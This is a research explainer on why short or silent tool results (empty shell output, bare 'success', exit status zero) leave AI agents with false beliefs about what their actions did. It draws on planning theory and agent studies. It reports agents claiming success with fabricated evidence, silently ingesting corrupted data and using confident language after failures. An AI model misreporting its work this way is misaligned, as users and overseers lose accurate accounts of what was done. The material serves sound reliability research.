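# Uninformative tool results and AI agents' false beliefs about what their actions did

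## What does a model see after it calls a tool?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model picks an action, the program carries it out, and the model reads the result before picking the next action. The actions are calls to tools, which are pieces of software that search the web, edit files, update a customer's record or send an email. Some tools only fetch information, but this report concerns those that change something. The model can't see those changes directly. It has only the text the call returned and whatever it had read before.

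That text, the tool result, is often very short: "success", a zero, or nothing. A short result is harmless when only one outcome could have produced it. But a tool might return the same word whether it created a file, found an old one already there, or wrote the file somewhere else. The model then cannot tell from the result which of these happened, and it may base its next steps and its final report to the user on the wrong one. In this report, a result is uninformative when it would be the same, or nearly so, under outcomes that make a difference to the task. The state is the actual condition of the files, records or services, and an agent can form false beliefs about what its actions did whenever the result is a poor guide to the state.

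### One call from start to finish

Suppose a user wants an agent to put this month's reports in a new folder. Before the work starts, the developer gives the model a list of tools, with a name, a description and a schema (a formal statement of the arguments the tool accepts) for each, but never the code behind them. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, "the model never runs anything on its own". It writes a structured request, here the tool name `create_directory` and the argument `reports`, and at that point nothing on the disk has changed.

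The harness, the program around the model, receives the request and runs the matching code. Developers can write their own harness or use a ready-made one, such as the one in Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)*, which runs the tools, passes messages back and forth, wraps errors and keeps track of the conversation. The code acts on the disk and returns a result. The harness puts the result in a new message and sends the whole conversation to the model again. The model then either requests another tool or writes its answer. For a few tools, including web search, Anthropic's servers do the harness's work, but the model still receives a result without seeing the code that produced it.

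The developer decides what a tool result contains. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the equivalent guide for the GPT models, leaves the format open (JSON, a common notation for structured data, or error codes, or plain text) and leaves the model to interpret it. In Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, both the content of a result and the flag that marks an error are optional, and one sample result contains only the identifier that ties it to its call. *Function calling* includes a sample final answer that gives the temperatures in Paris and Bogotá and adds that the model has sent an email to Bob. The temperatures had to come from a tool result, but the claim about the email could rest on a result that contained only "ok".

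Information is lost all along this route, starting before the tool runs. The model may want a *new* folder because last month's reports must stay out of it, but it passes the tool only a path, so the tool cannot check whether the outcome serves that purpose. Next, the code inside the tool often returns less information than it has.

The harness may then shorten the result. According to Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, cuts tool results off at 25,000 tokens by default (a token is a word or a piece of one). Some harnesses also shorten older results. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes a coding agent whose harness keeps the last five results in full and shrinks each earlier one to a single line. This is reasonable because people can skim past what they don't need, whereas a model uses memory and computation on every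 piece of text, and distracting text can harm its work. But a detail that the model read at step three may be gone from its context, the text it can read at a given moment, by step ten. The state can also change after the result arrives. The user or another program can move the folder a second later, and the model will normally learn of it only if it makes another call.

### A window and a line of text

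People often notice the results of their actions on a computer without asking to see them. Someone who creates a folder by hand usually does it in a window, which shows the new folder among the others. If a folder with that name already existed, the window shows that too, and opening it shows the files inside. Someone who corrects an address in a web form often sees the page reload with the address as the server stored it, including any misspellings.

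The model gets no such extra information by default. It could list the folder's contents, but it would have to choose to, and a result that reads like success gives it little reason to. This difference depends more on whether the interface is graphical or text-only than on whether a person or a model is using it. A person typing commands into a terminal gets the same lack of feedback, though they can also look at a file manager or remember what was on the disk yesterday.

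Tool results can include images as well as text, as they do when Claude operates a desktop through what Anthropic calls computer use. This brings what the model sees much closer to what a person at the screen would see. But the model sees the screen only when it or the harness captures a screenshot, and a screenshot of the wrong window doesn't help.

Designers can include in a tool's text output some of what a person would see in a window. In SWE-agent, the edit command ends by showing the updated contents of the open file, so the model can read the changed lines without making another call. Yang and colleagues built a separate interface for models partly because the ordinary Linux shell gave the model no feedback on an invalid edit.

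Many tools return less than that, probably because their developers started from code written for other programs to use. Anthropic lists building tools that merely wrap existing functions, whether or not those functions suit an agent, as a common error. A bare `true` is enough for an ordinary program because its programmer worked out in advance what the function could do and wrote the next line of code to match. A model decides what to do next after reading the result, so it has to decide without whatever the result leaves out.

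### Streams, statuses and bodies

Much of the text that reaches a model follows conventions far older than language models. A command on a Unix-like system writes its ordinary output to one channel, standard output, and what The Open Group's *stderr, stdin, stdout* (2001) calls diagnostic output, such as warnings and error messages, to another, standard error. Both typically go to the user's terminal, but, as Arch Linux's *stdin(3)* explains, the program that starts the command can send them elsewhere. For an agent, that program is the harness, so it determines whether the model reads both channels, one or neither. The command also returns a number when it ends, called the exit status, and by convention zero means that it reported no error. This number is separate from the text and reaches the model only if the harness includes it.

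Web services have a comparable pair. Tools communicate with them over HTTP, the protocol of the web, and every HTTP response carries a three-digit status code that classifies the outcome. In IANA's official list, the *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Status Code Registry*, codes starting with 2 indicate success, meaning that the server received, understood and accepted the action. Codes starting with 4 indicate a faulty request, and codes starting with 5 indicate a server failure. The most familiar success code is 200, or "OK", which according to Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke (2022), in *2xx Successful*, means that the request has succeeded.

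The response body is the content that comes with the status, and what it should contain depends on the kind of request. In an example on the reference site http.dev, a request to delete a record gets the status 200 and an eighteen-character body with one field, `deleted`, set to "true". The client cannot tell from this response whether the server looked for the record again before filling in the field or sets it to "true" every time.

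### Four kinds of uninformative result

Results that leave the model guessing come in four kinds:

- Nothing at all. The Unix command `mkdir reports` creates a folder and prints no text, because shell commands by custom keep quiet when they have no error to report.
- A bare status. In the command shell of the database MongoDB, the function `mkdir()` always returned `true`, as Pulo, in *shell mkdir should return whether a new directory was created*, complained.
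- A generic message. Where a command prints nothing, SWE-agent's harness inserts "Your command ran successfully and did not produce any output".
- An echo of the request. A file tool published with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools, returns "Successfully created directory" and then the path from the request, according to the code in Glama's *Create Directory*.

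The generic message is somewhat better than an empty result. Yang and colleagues added it for clarity, and it does show that the blank is not a transmission fault. But by their description, the message appears whenever a command produces no output, so a command that failed without printing anything would also get the message that it ran "successfully".

An echo is arguably the most misleading of these results, because it names a particular folder and readers naturally take such a detail as a sign that somebody looked. In the MCP tool, the detail comes straight from the model's own request. The code creates the folder using a path returned by a validity check, but prints the path the model supplied. If the two paths ever differ, the model sees the one it supplied, not the one that was used.

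### Three questions about one folder

It helps to ask three things of any result separately:

1. Did the call run? That is, did the request reach the tool, and did the code get to its end without reporting an error?
2. Did it do what the model asked?
3. What is the state now?

The second and third can easily differ. If someone has already made the folder, a call to create it can do nothing and the state will still be right. A call can also do its job and the state can be wrong a minute later, because another program has undone the change.

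Even for a change as simple as creating a folder, "success" often settles little beyond the first question. Under the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems, described in The Open Group's *mkdir* (2024), `mkdir` doesn't use standard output and uses standard error only for diagnostics, so a successful command returns only an exit status. Without options, a status of zero means that the command created every folder on its list. With the option `-p`, which also creates any missing parent folders, zero means that each folder is either new or was already there. The agent can then conclude that a folder of that name existed when the command finished, but not that the command made it or that it is as the request described. Suppose an agent runs `mkdir -p -m 700 reports`, which asks for a folder that only its owner can open. If a `reports` folder open to everyone was already there, the command leaves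 its permissions unchanged and exits with zero.

An error status does not reliably show the system's state either. The Open Group warns that a `mkdir` command that returns an error may still have created some of the folders it was given.

The MCP tool already calls a function that can supply the missing information. The code that Glama reproduces calls `mkdir`, a standard JavaScript function, with a setting that tolerates existing folders. According to documentation from Deno, which makes software for running JavaScript, `mkdir` with that setting returns the path of the first folder it created. According to a companion entry, the path can be undefined if the function created none. The tool's code discards this value and prints its fixed sentence. The tool's description does mention that the call succeeds when the folder already exists, so a model that takes the description into account can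 discount the word "created". The Model Context Protocol project offers its servers as teaching examples, not as production-ready software, but teaching examples do get copied.

Pulo, a MongoDB engineer, ran into the same gap in ordinary programming. Test scripts needed to create their own directories so that several runs could work at once without interfering with each other. With a function that always returned `true`, two runs could both treat the same directory as their own. Pulo also expected users to misread the value as "okay, that has been done". The request, which MongoDB's developers later marked as done, proposed replacing the single value with two fields, `exists` and `created`.

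| What comes back | If `reports` did not exist | If `reports` existed and held files |
|---|---|---|
| `mkdir -p reports` | no text, exit status 0 | no text, exit status 0 |
| MCP example tool | "Successfully created directory reports" | "Successfully created directory reports" |
| MongoDB shell, before the request | `true` | `true` |
| JavaScript function inside the MCP tool | path of the new folder | undefined |
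| Pulo's proposal | `exists: true, created: true` | `exists: true, created: false` |

The first three rows are the same in both columns, so they are uninformative for an agent that needs a new folder. `created` answers the second question. `exists` doesn't quite answer the third. Pulo points out that it would always be true, since a failure would have raised an error instead, so its value is inferred from the lack of an error without checking the disk again.

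The table doesn't show what is inside the folder. An agent that assumed `reports` was an empty scratch folder and deleted it when finished would delete the user's old files along with its own. In a similar real incident, an agent moved files into a folder that it wrongly believed existed, and the user lost those files.

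## How does an uninformative result turn into a false belief?

Most attempts to create a folder succeed, so an agent that believes its folder exists will usually be right, even if the tool returned nothing useful. This makes the occasional false belief hard to notice. The agent had good grounds to expect success before the call, and nothing in the result contradicted that expectation.

### How much silence is worth

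Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how far a result should move a belief. If *r* is the result, then

$$\frac{P(\text{made} \mid r)}{P(\text{not made} \mid r)} = \frac{P(\text{made})}{P(\text{not made})} \times \frac{P(r \mid \text{made})}{P(r \mid \text{not made})}$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds that the call created the folder, before the result arrives. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of that result if the call succeeded divided by its probability if the call failed. If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the result doesn't change the odds.

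Suppose, for illustration, that a call to create a folder succeeds 95% of the time and never produces any text when it succeeds. If a failure produces no text either, the agent should be exactly as confident after the call as before it, at 95%. That may be good enough for one folder. But if a task needs ten such steps, and each succeeds or fails independently, the probability that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. An agent that assumes every step succeeded will be wrong about at least one of them in about four runs out of ten.

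Now suppose only 2% of failures go unreported. Silence is then fifty times as probable after a success as after a failure, so the odds rise from 19 to 1 to 950 to 1. The agent can be about 99.9% confident that one silent step succeeded, and about 99% confident that ten silent steps all did.

| Share of failures that go unreported | Confidence in one silent step | Confidence in ten silent steps |
|---|---|---|
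| 100% | 95% | 60% |
| 50% | 97.4% | 77% |
| 10% | 99.5% | 95% |
| 2% | 99.9% | 99% |

A lack of output is therefore good evidence of success when the tool reliably reports errors. An agent can learn more from a shell command that prints nothing than from a web service that returns "success" for every request. But the agent has to know which kind of tool it is using, and the result rarely shows this. An agent that assumes its tool reliably reports errors (bottom row) when it doesn't (top row) will be 99% confident in a chain of steps that has a 60% chance of being right.

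The ten-step figures are only a rough guide, because real failures tend to occur together. A full disk, for example, would make all ten steps fail. This clustering means that flawless runs are more common than the table implies, and that bad runs include more failures.

Even a tool that reports every error may not report what changed. Suppose the 95% consists of a 90% chance that the call makes a new folder and a 5% chance that it finds an old one. `mkdir -p` prints nothing in either case, because finding an old folder isn't an error. If 2% of failures go unreported, silence nearly rules out the possibility that there is no folder, but the odds of a new folder rather than an old one remain 18 to 1. An agent that intends to delete the folder when it finishes still has about a one in twenty chance of deleting somebody else's.

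### The prediction that is left over

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set out the general version of this calculation. They study agents, such as a robot in an office building, that can't see the state directly and instead keep a belief, which is a probability for each state the world might be in. After an action *a* and an observation *o*, the new belief in a state *s′* is

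$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s', a, o)\,\sum_s T(s, a, s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

Here *T* is the probability that the action leads from *s* to *s′*, and *O* is the probability of that observation if the world is now in *s′*. The sum is a prediction the agent could have worked out before acting. *O* corrects the prediction using what the agent saw. If *O* has the same value for every state, it cancels out, and the new belief is the same as the prediction.

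Their worked example has four squares in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look alike. The agent is equally likely to start on any of those three. When it tries to move east, it succeeds nine times out of ten and otherwise moves west (it stays put if there is no square to move to). If it doesn't see the goal after one move, its belief is 10% for the first square and 45% each for the second and fourth. If it tries to move east again and still doesn't see the goal, it can be 74% sure that it is on the fourth. Seeing an ordinary square is informative here because the goal would have looked different.

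If the goal had looked like every other square, the agent would have assigned probabilities of 6.7%, 30%, 33.3% and 30% to the four squares after its first move. These numbers come entirely from the starting probabilities and the reliability of its movements. The agent would have considered the goal its most likely location, at 33.3%, although it had seen nothing to support that.

Kaelbling and colleagues concluded that remembering only the most probable state isn't enough for an agent in general. An agent that doesn't keep track of its own uncertainty can't tell when to read a map or ask for directions. A language model does something similar to remembering only the most probable state when it writes "I've created the folder" after an uninformative result. The sentence records the most likely outcome and leaves out the chance that the folder wasn't created. At the next step, the model reads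 that sentence as part of its context. The conversation format separates the model's messages from tool results, but it doesn't mark which of the model's sentences are based on a result and which are based on an expectation.

An early Unix agent was designed to record its predictions as facts. *Building Softbots for UNIX* (Etzioni, Lesh and Segal, 1994) describes a program that planned sequences of shell commands using descriptions of their effects. These descriptions distinguished effects that change the world, as with `mv`, from effects that only give the program information, as with `ls`. Whenever a command ran successfully, the program added the described effects to its record of the world. For a command like `mv`, these effects were predictions, reliable only if the description was accurate and the command reported its failures.

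*Shaking the foundations* (2021) offers a theoretical reason why a language model might believe its own sentences. It considers models that learn to predict records of experts at work. In such records, an action is evidence about the world because the expert acted on something they knew. For example, someone who writes that cheeseburgers are on the menu has probably read the menu. When the model generates that sentence, nobody has read the menu, but if it handles the sentence like any other text, it will infer that cheeseburgers are available. The paper calls this a self-delusion and argues that a model has to treat its own actions as things it did rather than things it observed. The argument is mathematical and gives no estimate of how often today's agents make this mistake.

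Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, describe how one such mistake can spread. An agent predicts that a door has opened, plans its route through the next room, and may keep relying on the prediction even after it tries and fails to walk through. They found that false predictions became more common as plans grew longer. However, their large-scale tests used a simulator that imitates GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the rates are probably weak evidence about current agents.

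### Whether agents act on what the result says

Bayes' rule describes how an ideal reasoner would update, and language models may not behave that way. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a result affects what an agent does next in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. In AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, they paused an agent just after it wrote to a database. They either kept the write or undid it, and independently varied whether the agent saw the original success message or a failure message. Either GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then continued from that point.

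| State of the database | Tasks completed after a success message | Tasks completed after a failure message |
|---|---|---|
| Write missing | 28% | 45% |
| Write present | 49% | 38% |

Agents did better when the message matched the database and worse when it contradicted it, as one would expect if they trust their tool results. False failure messages also led to duplicate writes. In tasks where the original write had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs after a false failure message, compared with 4% after a true success message.

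The agents didn't rely only on the messages, though. After a success message, they repeated the original request in 53% of runs where the write was missing and 10% of runs where it was present. Something other than the message must have alerted them, perhaps a later call that failed to find the data.

The wording may explain part of the difference in the table, since the failure message stated outright that no data had changed, while the success message was the app's ordinary confirmation. The researchers also had to create the mismatch, because all 72 writes that reported success in the original AppWorld runs had taken effect.

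On the other benchmark, in which agents fill in a grid such as a weekly plan, agents held false beliefs without any such intervention. Agents declared themselves finished in 1,074 runs, and in 393 of those the grid contained a wrong value that a tool result had confirmed as set. The confirmation was accurate, because the tool had stored what the agent asked it to store, but it gave no information about whether the value was correct.

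Agents can trust the data they read just as readily. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave agents truncated or corrupted data with no sign of a fault. In 91% of the runs with such data, the agent repeated the call at most once. They call this "silent ingestion", meaning that the agent accepts the faulty data on first contact and bases its answer on it. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) similarly attributes most of the fabrication it measured to the need to infer a failure that the input does not indicate.

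### Acting with and without feedback

Kaelbling and colleagues point out that an agent needs no feedback while carrying out a plan if it knows the starting state and its actions always have the same effects. Creating a folder on an empty disk that nobody else uses comes close to meeting both conditions. If the agent is unsure about either one, it can plan better by using feedback.

Researchers have also studied conformant planning, which looks for plans that work despite uncertainty, without the agent observing anything. *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (2011) groups all the states that an agent can't tell apart into one set, and accepts a plan only if it reaches the goal from every state in the set, whichever of their possible effects the actions have. If the agent has the right permissions and no ordinary file is in the way, `mkdir -p reports` is a one-step conformant plan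 for having a folder called `reports`, but it doesn't guarantee that the folder is new.

Some goals have no conformant plan. *Answer Set Planning* (2022), a survey, gives the example of a security robot that must make sure a window is locked. The robot knows that the window is closed but not whether it is locked. Flipping the lock locks an unlocked window and unlocks a locked one, so no fixed sequence of actions works in both cases and the robot has to check the window first. An agent that doesn't know whether a setting is on or off has the same problem with a tool that toggles it.

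The programs that planned with Unix commands in the 1990s could explicitly represent this kind of ignorance. The softbot of Etzioni and colleagues could treat a statement as true, false or unknown. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) contrasts the older assumption that a fact missing from the program's model is false with the assumption that it is unknown and the program must find out whether it is true. The planner in *Leap Before You Look* could act before it knew whether an action would have the desired effect, but it eventually had to verify the effect.

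A language model can write that it doesn't know whether a call worked, but the usual agent loop doesn't require it to. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) observes that common agent designs treat the returned response as an accurate account of what happened. Models also tend to sound confident. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that, in one set of simulated customer-service tasks, agents used confident language whether or not their actions had succeeded.

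### Two histories that look the same

Not every gap in a result matters. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, proposes a test for the gaps that do. Let *h* and *h′* be two histories, meaning two versions of what has happened so far, and let Γ(*h*) be everything the agent can see of *h* through its tools. Let *A*(*h*) be the set of next steps that are safe after *h* and consistent with the task. The interface is operationally ambiguous when

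$$\Gamma(h) = \Gamma(h') \quad \text{and} \quad A(h) \cap A(h') = \varnothing$$

Two histories can look identical to an agent even though no single next step is safe in both. In Wang's example, the response to a write gets lost, so the agent can't tell whether the change was made. Trying again might repeat the change, and not trying again might leave it undone.

Suppose the user has asked the agent to delete any folder it created and leave everything else alone. The agent should delete the `reports` folder if its `mkdir -p` call created it, but keep the folder if it already existed. The command prints nothing in either case, and if the agent can only delete or keep the folder, neither choice is right in both cases. The lack of output would be harmless if the user only wanted a file saved under a name that nobody else uses, because saving the file is fine whether or not the folder already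 existed.

Wang describes two remedies. One is to make the histories distinguishable, so that Γ(*h*) and Γ(*h′*) differ. Pulo's proposed `created` field would do this. The other remedy is to make some next step safe in both, so that the two sets of safe steps overlap. The agent could remove the files it wrote and then call `rmdir`, a Unix command that deletes a folder only if it is empty. An old folder with the user's files in it would survive, and a new one would disappear. (An old folder that was already empty would disappear too, so the protection isn't complete.)

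In planning terms, the first remedy adds feedback, and the second makes possible a conformant plan, which works without feedback. The second remedy protects the user's files but doesn't correct the agent's false belief. An agent that calls `rmdir` safely may still have wrongly told the user that it created a new folder for the job.

### Can better reasoning make up for a poor result?

Wang argues that when two histories look the same to an agent but require different next steps, stronger reasoning alone "cannot guarantee" the right one. This is logically correct, because an agent that receives the same input in both cases has no basis for acting differently. It may guess well if one history is much more common, but it can still be wrong.

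*Belief-State Engine* (2026) goes further and claims that no amount of reasoning over the raw text of a history recovers what Bayesian updating provides automatically. This may fairly describe how language models perform, but it seems too strong as a claim about information. The belief in Kaelbling and colleagues' formula is calculated from the history and a model of the world, so a perfect reasoner with the same history and model could calculate it too. Explicit probabilities also don't make an uninformative result informative, because the formula just returns the prediction when the likelihood ratio is 1.

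The obvious objection to Wang is that an agent can look again. Reasoning can't replace a missing observation, but it can lead the agent to make one. For example, the agent can list the contents of `reports` before deciding whether to delete the folder, and listing is safe whichever history is true. An agent with a suitable read-only tool therefore nearly always has a safe next step, so the definition of operational ambiguity, taken literally, rarely applies to it. Wang's framework can accommodate this by counting the means of checking as part of the interface, but that narrows the claim considerably.

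However, an agent will check only if it sees a reason to. Kaelbling and colleagues do not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, because an ideal agent weighs both by what they are worth. If an agent is 95% confident that an item was created, an extra call to check is clearly worth making before an irreversible deletion, but perhaps not before saving a note. Rounding 95% up to "created" produces the false belief and also makes the extra call appear worthless, so the agent has no reason to make it.

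There is some evidence that reasoning helps. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from writing out their reasoning, the share of runs that ended in a fabricated answer rose by 8.3 percentage points. In Wang's experiments, an added check of the outcome didn't help one of three models, apparently because its reports were already cautious enough to avoid the false claims in question. Even when such an agent can't determine what happened, it can tell the user that the outcome is unknown.

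Checking a folder after writing a file shows the agent only the folder's current state. If the new file replaced an older one with the same name, the folder looks the same as it would if the older file had never existed. The agent could tell the difference only if it had checked the folder before writing or the tool had reported the replacement.

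## What goes wrong when a shell command prints nothing or returns zero?

Standard Unix commands are fairly good at reporting failures, so their silence is usually good evidence of success. But agents that work in a shell, the program that reads and runs typed commands, still misjudge quiet results. Sometimes the shell returns another command's status instead of the failed command's. A program may also prompt for input, receive none and exit as though it had succeeded.

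### Who the silence was for

Printing nothing works well for a person at a terminal, who can check the result afterwards, and for other programs. On Unix, one command's output often becomes another's input, and a status message such as "3 files moved" would get mixed up with the data.

*RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026; a different group from SWE-agent's) studies agents that run shell commands. It argues that silence and exit statuses both "assume a person who watches the program". This seems truer of silence than of exit statuses, which scripts routinely test. But a script's author can settle in advance what each status means, whereas an agent often writes its command on the spot.

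The meaning of an exit status varies by program. `grep`, which searches text, returns 1 when it finds no match, although nothing has gone wrong. `find`, which searches for files, returns 0 when it finds none. Zero therefore means roughly that the program finished without what its developers counted as an error, whether or not it changed anything.

An agent that puts several commands on one line gets only one status for all of them. If semicolons separate the commands, the shell returns the status of the last one. If an earlier command fails, the only sign is whatever text it printed. Joining the commands with `&&` is safer, because the shell then stops at the first failure.

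### A failure at the wrong end of a pipe

A pipe, written `|`, sends one command's output to another. For example, `pytest tests/ifds | tail -5` runs a group of tests with pytest, a Python testing tool, and shows only the last five lines of output. Agents probably do this to keep long test output out of their context. By default, the shell returns the exit status of the last command in the pipe, which here is `tail`. Since `tail` succeeds if it can print what it receives, the status is zero even if pytest failed.

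With the shell setting `pipefail`, the pipe instead returns the status of the rightmost command that failed, or zero if none did. This causes some false alarms. `head -1` quits after one line, and if the command before it is still writing, the system normally kills that command, which `pipefail` counts as a failure. A `grep` that finds no match also makes the pipe fail.

Agents can lose the error message as well as the status. Adding `2>/dev/null` to a command discards everything it writes to standard error. People use this to hide tiresome warnings, but it hides useful ones too.

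Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, recorded agents doing both. Many software projects have an instruction file for coding agents, which the harness loads at the start of each session. In pyflow, a tool for analysing Python code, this file listed `pytest tests/ifds` as the command for running one group of tests. The developers moved those tests to another folder in July 2026 but did not update the instruction. The researchers planted small bugs in pyflow and asked Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, running in Claude Code, to fix them. They compared runs with the outdated line, a corrected line and no line at all.

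Each model did 40 runs with the outdated line. In 64 of these 80 runs, at least one call ran no tests, and Claude Code flagged none of those calls as an error. Every agent that ran the command piped its output through `tail` or `head`. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check of the fix tested nothing, which never happened in its 40 runs with the corrected line. Haiku used the old path in 38 runs and discarded standard error in 16 of them.

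This did the agents little harm. They fixed the bug in 79 of the 80 runs, the same number as with the corrected line, and nearly all of them went on to run real tests. Sonnet needed 7.8 tool calls per run instead of 5.8, a difference that the researchers call exploratory. It also needed 7.8 when the line was missing, because it then had to work out how to run the tests. The false success was probably short-lived because a model could still see the problem in the output. In every Sonnet run, the first such call printed that the folder didn't exist and that no tests had run, even though it returned zero.

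Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest setting `pipefail`, though they did not test it, and they warn that it doesn't help when an agent hides the error. That warning may be slightly too pessimistic, because discarding standard error doesn't change the exit status. With `pipefail` set, the call would still report a failure, so the agent would know that something had gone wrong, though perhaps not what.

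### The `cd` that went nowhere

An agent has much less to go on when there is no text at all. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, describe a run in which GPT-5 had to build a website inside a git repository, a folder whose history the program git keeps track of. The agent started in a folder called `/app`. At step 2 it tried to find the repository and move into it:

```
REPO_DIR=$(dirname "$(find . -name .git | head -1)"); cd "$REPO_DIR"
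```

The command printed nothing, and the agent assumed it was now inside the repository. It wrote every page of the site in `/app`. At step 23 it ran `git add -A` to stage its work, and the command failed with an error that the directory was not a repository.

Zhao and colleagues say that the `cd` silently failed. More likely, it succeeded. The line is meant to look for `.git`, the hidden folder in which git keeps its records, then work out which folder contains it and go there. If no such folder exists below `/app`, the line runs like this:

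1. `find` prints nothing and returns zero, because finding nothing isn't an error.
2. `head -1` has no first line to pass on, so `dirname`, which works out the containing folder, receives an empty string.
3. `dirname` prints a single dot. The standard from The Open Group requires this for an empty string, and the manual from GNU, whose versions of these commands run on most Linux systems, gives the same output for any string without a slash.
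4. A dot means the current folder, so `cd` moves the agent to where it already is.

This account is inferred from the command line, but it is consistent with the later failure of `git add`. If `find` had located a working repository, the agent would have ended up inside it and `git add` would have worked.

On this account no command failed, so `pipefail` would have made no difference. The blank result was uninformative because `cd` would also have printed nothing if it had moved to the right folder. A fixed message in place of the blank would have been just as ambiguous. The agent could have found out where it was by adding `pwd`, which prints the current folder.

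At step 6, the agent ran two git commands to set up a branch, and the published diagram shows no output for these either. This is odd because git normally stops outside a repository with the same error that the agent saw at step 23. Either the diagram omits some output or the harness never passed it on. If the harness dropped it, the agent missed its best chance to notice the mistake because of a separate problem unrelated to `cd`.

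### What went wrong in 1,184 failed runs

The website run comes from Zhao and colleagues' collection of runs by seven models in three harnesses on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks whose tests check only the final state. They kept 89 tasks with a full set of runs, then discarded some broken runs. That left 1,794 runs, 1,184 of which had failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each run, and two people then independently reviewed the whole record and settled every label.

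For each failed run, they marked the decisive error, meaning the mistake that in hindsight determined the outcome. They also marked the first visible sign of trouble and the point after which the agent never recovered.

| Point in a failed run | Median step |
|---|---|
| Decisive error | 7 |
| No recovery after this point | about 12 |
| First visible sign | about 16 |
| End of the run | 27 |

So the typical failure began about nine steps before any sign of it appeared in the record. The `cd` run was an extreme case, taking 21 steps.

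The researchers attribute 57.9% of decisive errors to what they call epistemic causes, in which the agent ignored, forgot or misread available information that it needed. Another 32.8% came from a lack of knowledge or skill, and 9.4% mostly from obstacles in the environment.

The 57.9% figure includes failures that poor tool results did not cause. Misread output accounts for only 4.4% of all decisive errors. In another 14.9%, the agent neglected a requirement stated in the task, which has nothing to do with tool results. The largest group, at 30.7%, is unverified assumptions about the task or its environment. The silent `cd` seems to belong in this group, but the group also includes errors made after informative tool results. In the paper's main example, the shell printed `sudo: not found`, which means the program is missing, and the agent concluded that it lacked permission to create a folder.

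Visible error signals appeared in 72% of failed runs and 74% of successful ones. Agents responded to at least one signal before it was too late in 92% of the successful runs, but in only 37% of the failed ones. This suggests that many failures had more to do with how agents used their results than with what the results left out. However, the comparison is observational, and some signals may have been harder to interpret than others.

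A model reviewing the same text does not do much better. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening steps of 600 runs, cut off at various points, and asked whether each run could still succeed. It identified 18.2% of the runs that could not when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the main requirements.

In 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed success with made-up evidence. In 84% of those cases the fabrication began at or after the point of no return, so it usually followed the failure rather than causing it. The runs date from May 2025 onward and involve models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so newer agents may well have different rates.

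### Questions that nobody answers

In the website run, every command probably did what the agent typed. Yang and colleagues study programs that return zero without performing the requested action. Many commands prompt for a confirmation or a password before they act, or open a text editor and wait for the user to save a file.

The harness controls the program's input, so it determines what happens next. If the harness has closed the input, the program reads an end-of-file marker instead of an answer and does whatever its developers chose for that case. If the input is open but nobody is typing, the program waits, usually until it reaches a time limit.

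Yang and colleagues use the term "false return" for a call that ends with status zero although the program hasn't performed the requested action. To find out how common false returns are, they assembled Litmus, a catalogue of 158 ways to invoke 77 programs that normally ask for input. They ran each invocation three times with its input closed, three times with an open pipe that carried no data, and, where possible, three times at a simulated terminal with nobody typing. After each run, they used a separate check to establish whether the action had taken place.

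| Outcome | Input closed (156) | Open pipe (157) | Terminal (125) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waited until stopped | 14 | 101 | 123 |
| Returned an error | 81 | 35 | 0 |
| Returned zero without acting | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Acted without the confirmation | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Finished normally without a reply | 31 | 13 | 2 |

With closed input, 18 of the 156 invocations, or 11.5%, were false returns. `docker system prune`, which clears unused data, and `rm -i`, which asks before deleting each file, deleted nothing. `tar -w` skipped every file in the archive. In another 12 cases, the program went ahead without confirmation. `ssh-keygen`, for instance, created a security key with an empty passphrase.

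About half of the programs returned a proper error. The 11.5% rate also comes from commands the researchers chose because those commands prompt for input, so the rate for shell commands in general must be far lower.

Most harnesses create the conditions for false returns. When no terminal is attached, as when an agent runs unattended on a server, seven of the eight that Yang and colleagues tested close the input of an ordinary command. Terminus 2, which types into a terminal that stays open, is the exception. When a person has started the harness from a terminal, the harnesses differ more:

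| Harness | Program's input | At the time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | closed | moves the command to the background after 120 seconds |
| Codex CLI | closed | returns to the agent after 10 seconds |
| Gemini CLI | a terminal of its own | ends the command after 300 idle seconds |
| OpenCode | closed | ends the command after 120 seconds |
| mini-SWE-agent | the user's terminal | kills the command after 30 seconds |
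| Goose | closed, but the user's terminal is within reach | no limit |
| Aider | a terminal of its own | no limit |
| Terminus 2 | a terminal that stays open | no limit |

Claude Code also sets git's text editor to `true`, a command that does nothing and returns zero. Normally, `git rebase -i` opens an editor so the user can review a plan for rewriting the project's history. Under Claude Code, `true` exits at once, so git carries out the plan without review and returns zero.

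Agents seldom get stuck waiting for input. Researchers counted 1,345 calls that did so in 89,047 public agent runs, and 339 of them came from one tool that asks permission to download a package manager. But this count doesn't measure how often closed input made a command return as if it had worked, since a program with closed input usually doesn't wait. To get a rough idea, the researchers replayed 123 of the waits. Seventy recurred, and closing the input ended all of them. Of these 70 commands, 41 returned zero, including 12 that hadn't done their work and 6 that had printed a failure but were part of a pipe that hid their exit status.

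### Telling the agent what the program is waiting for

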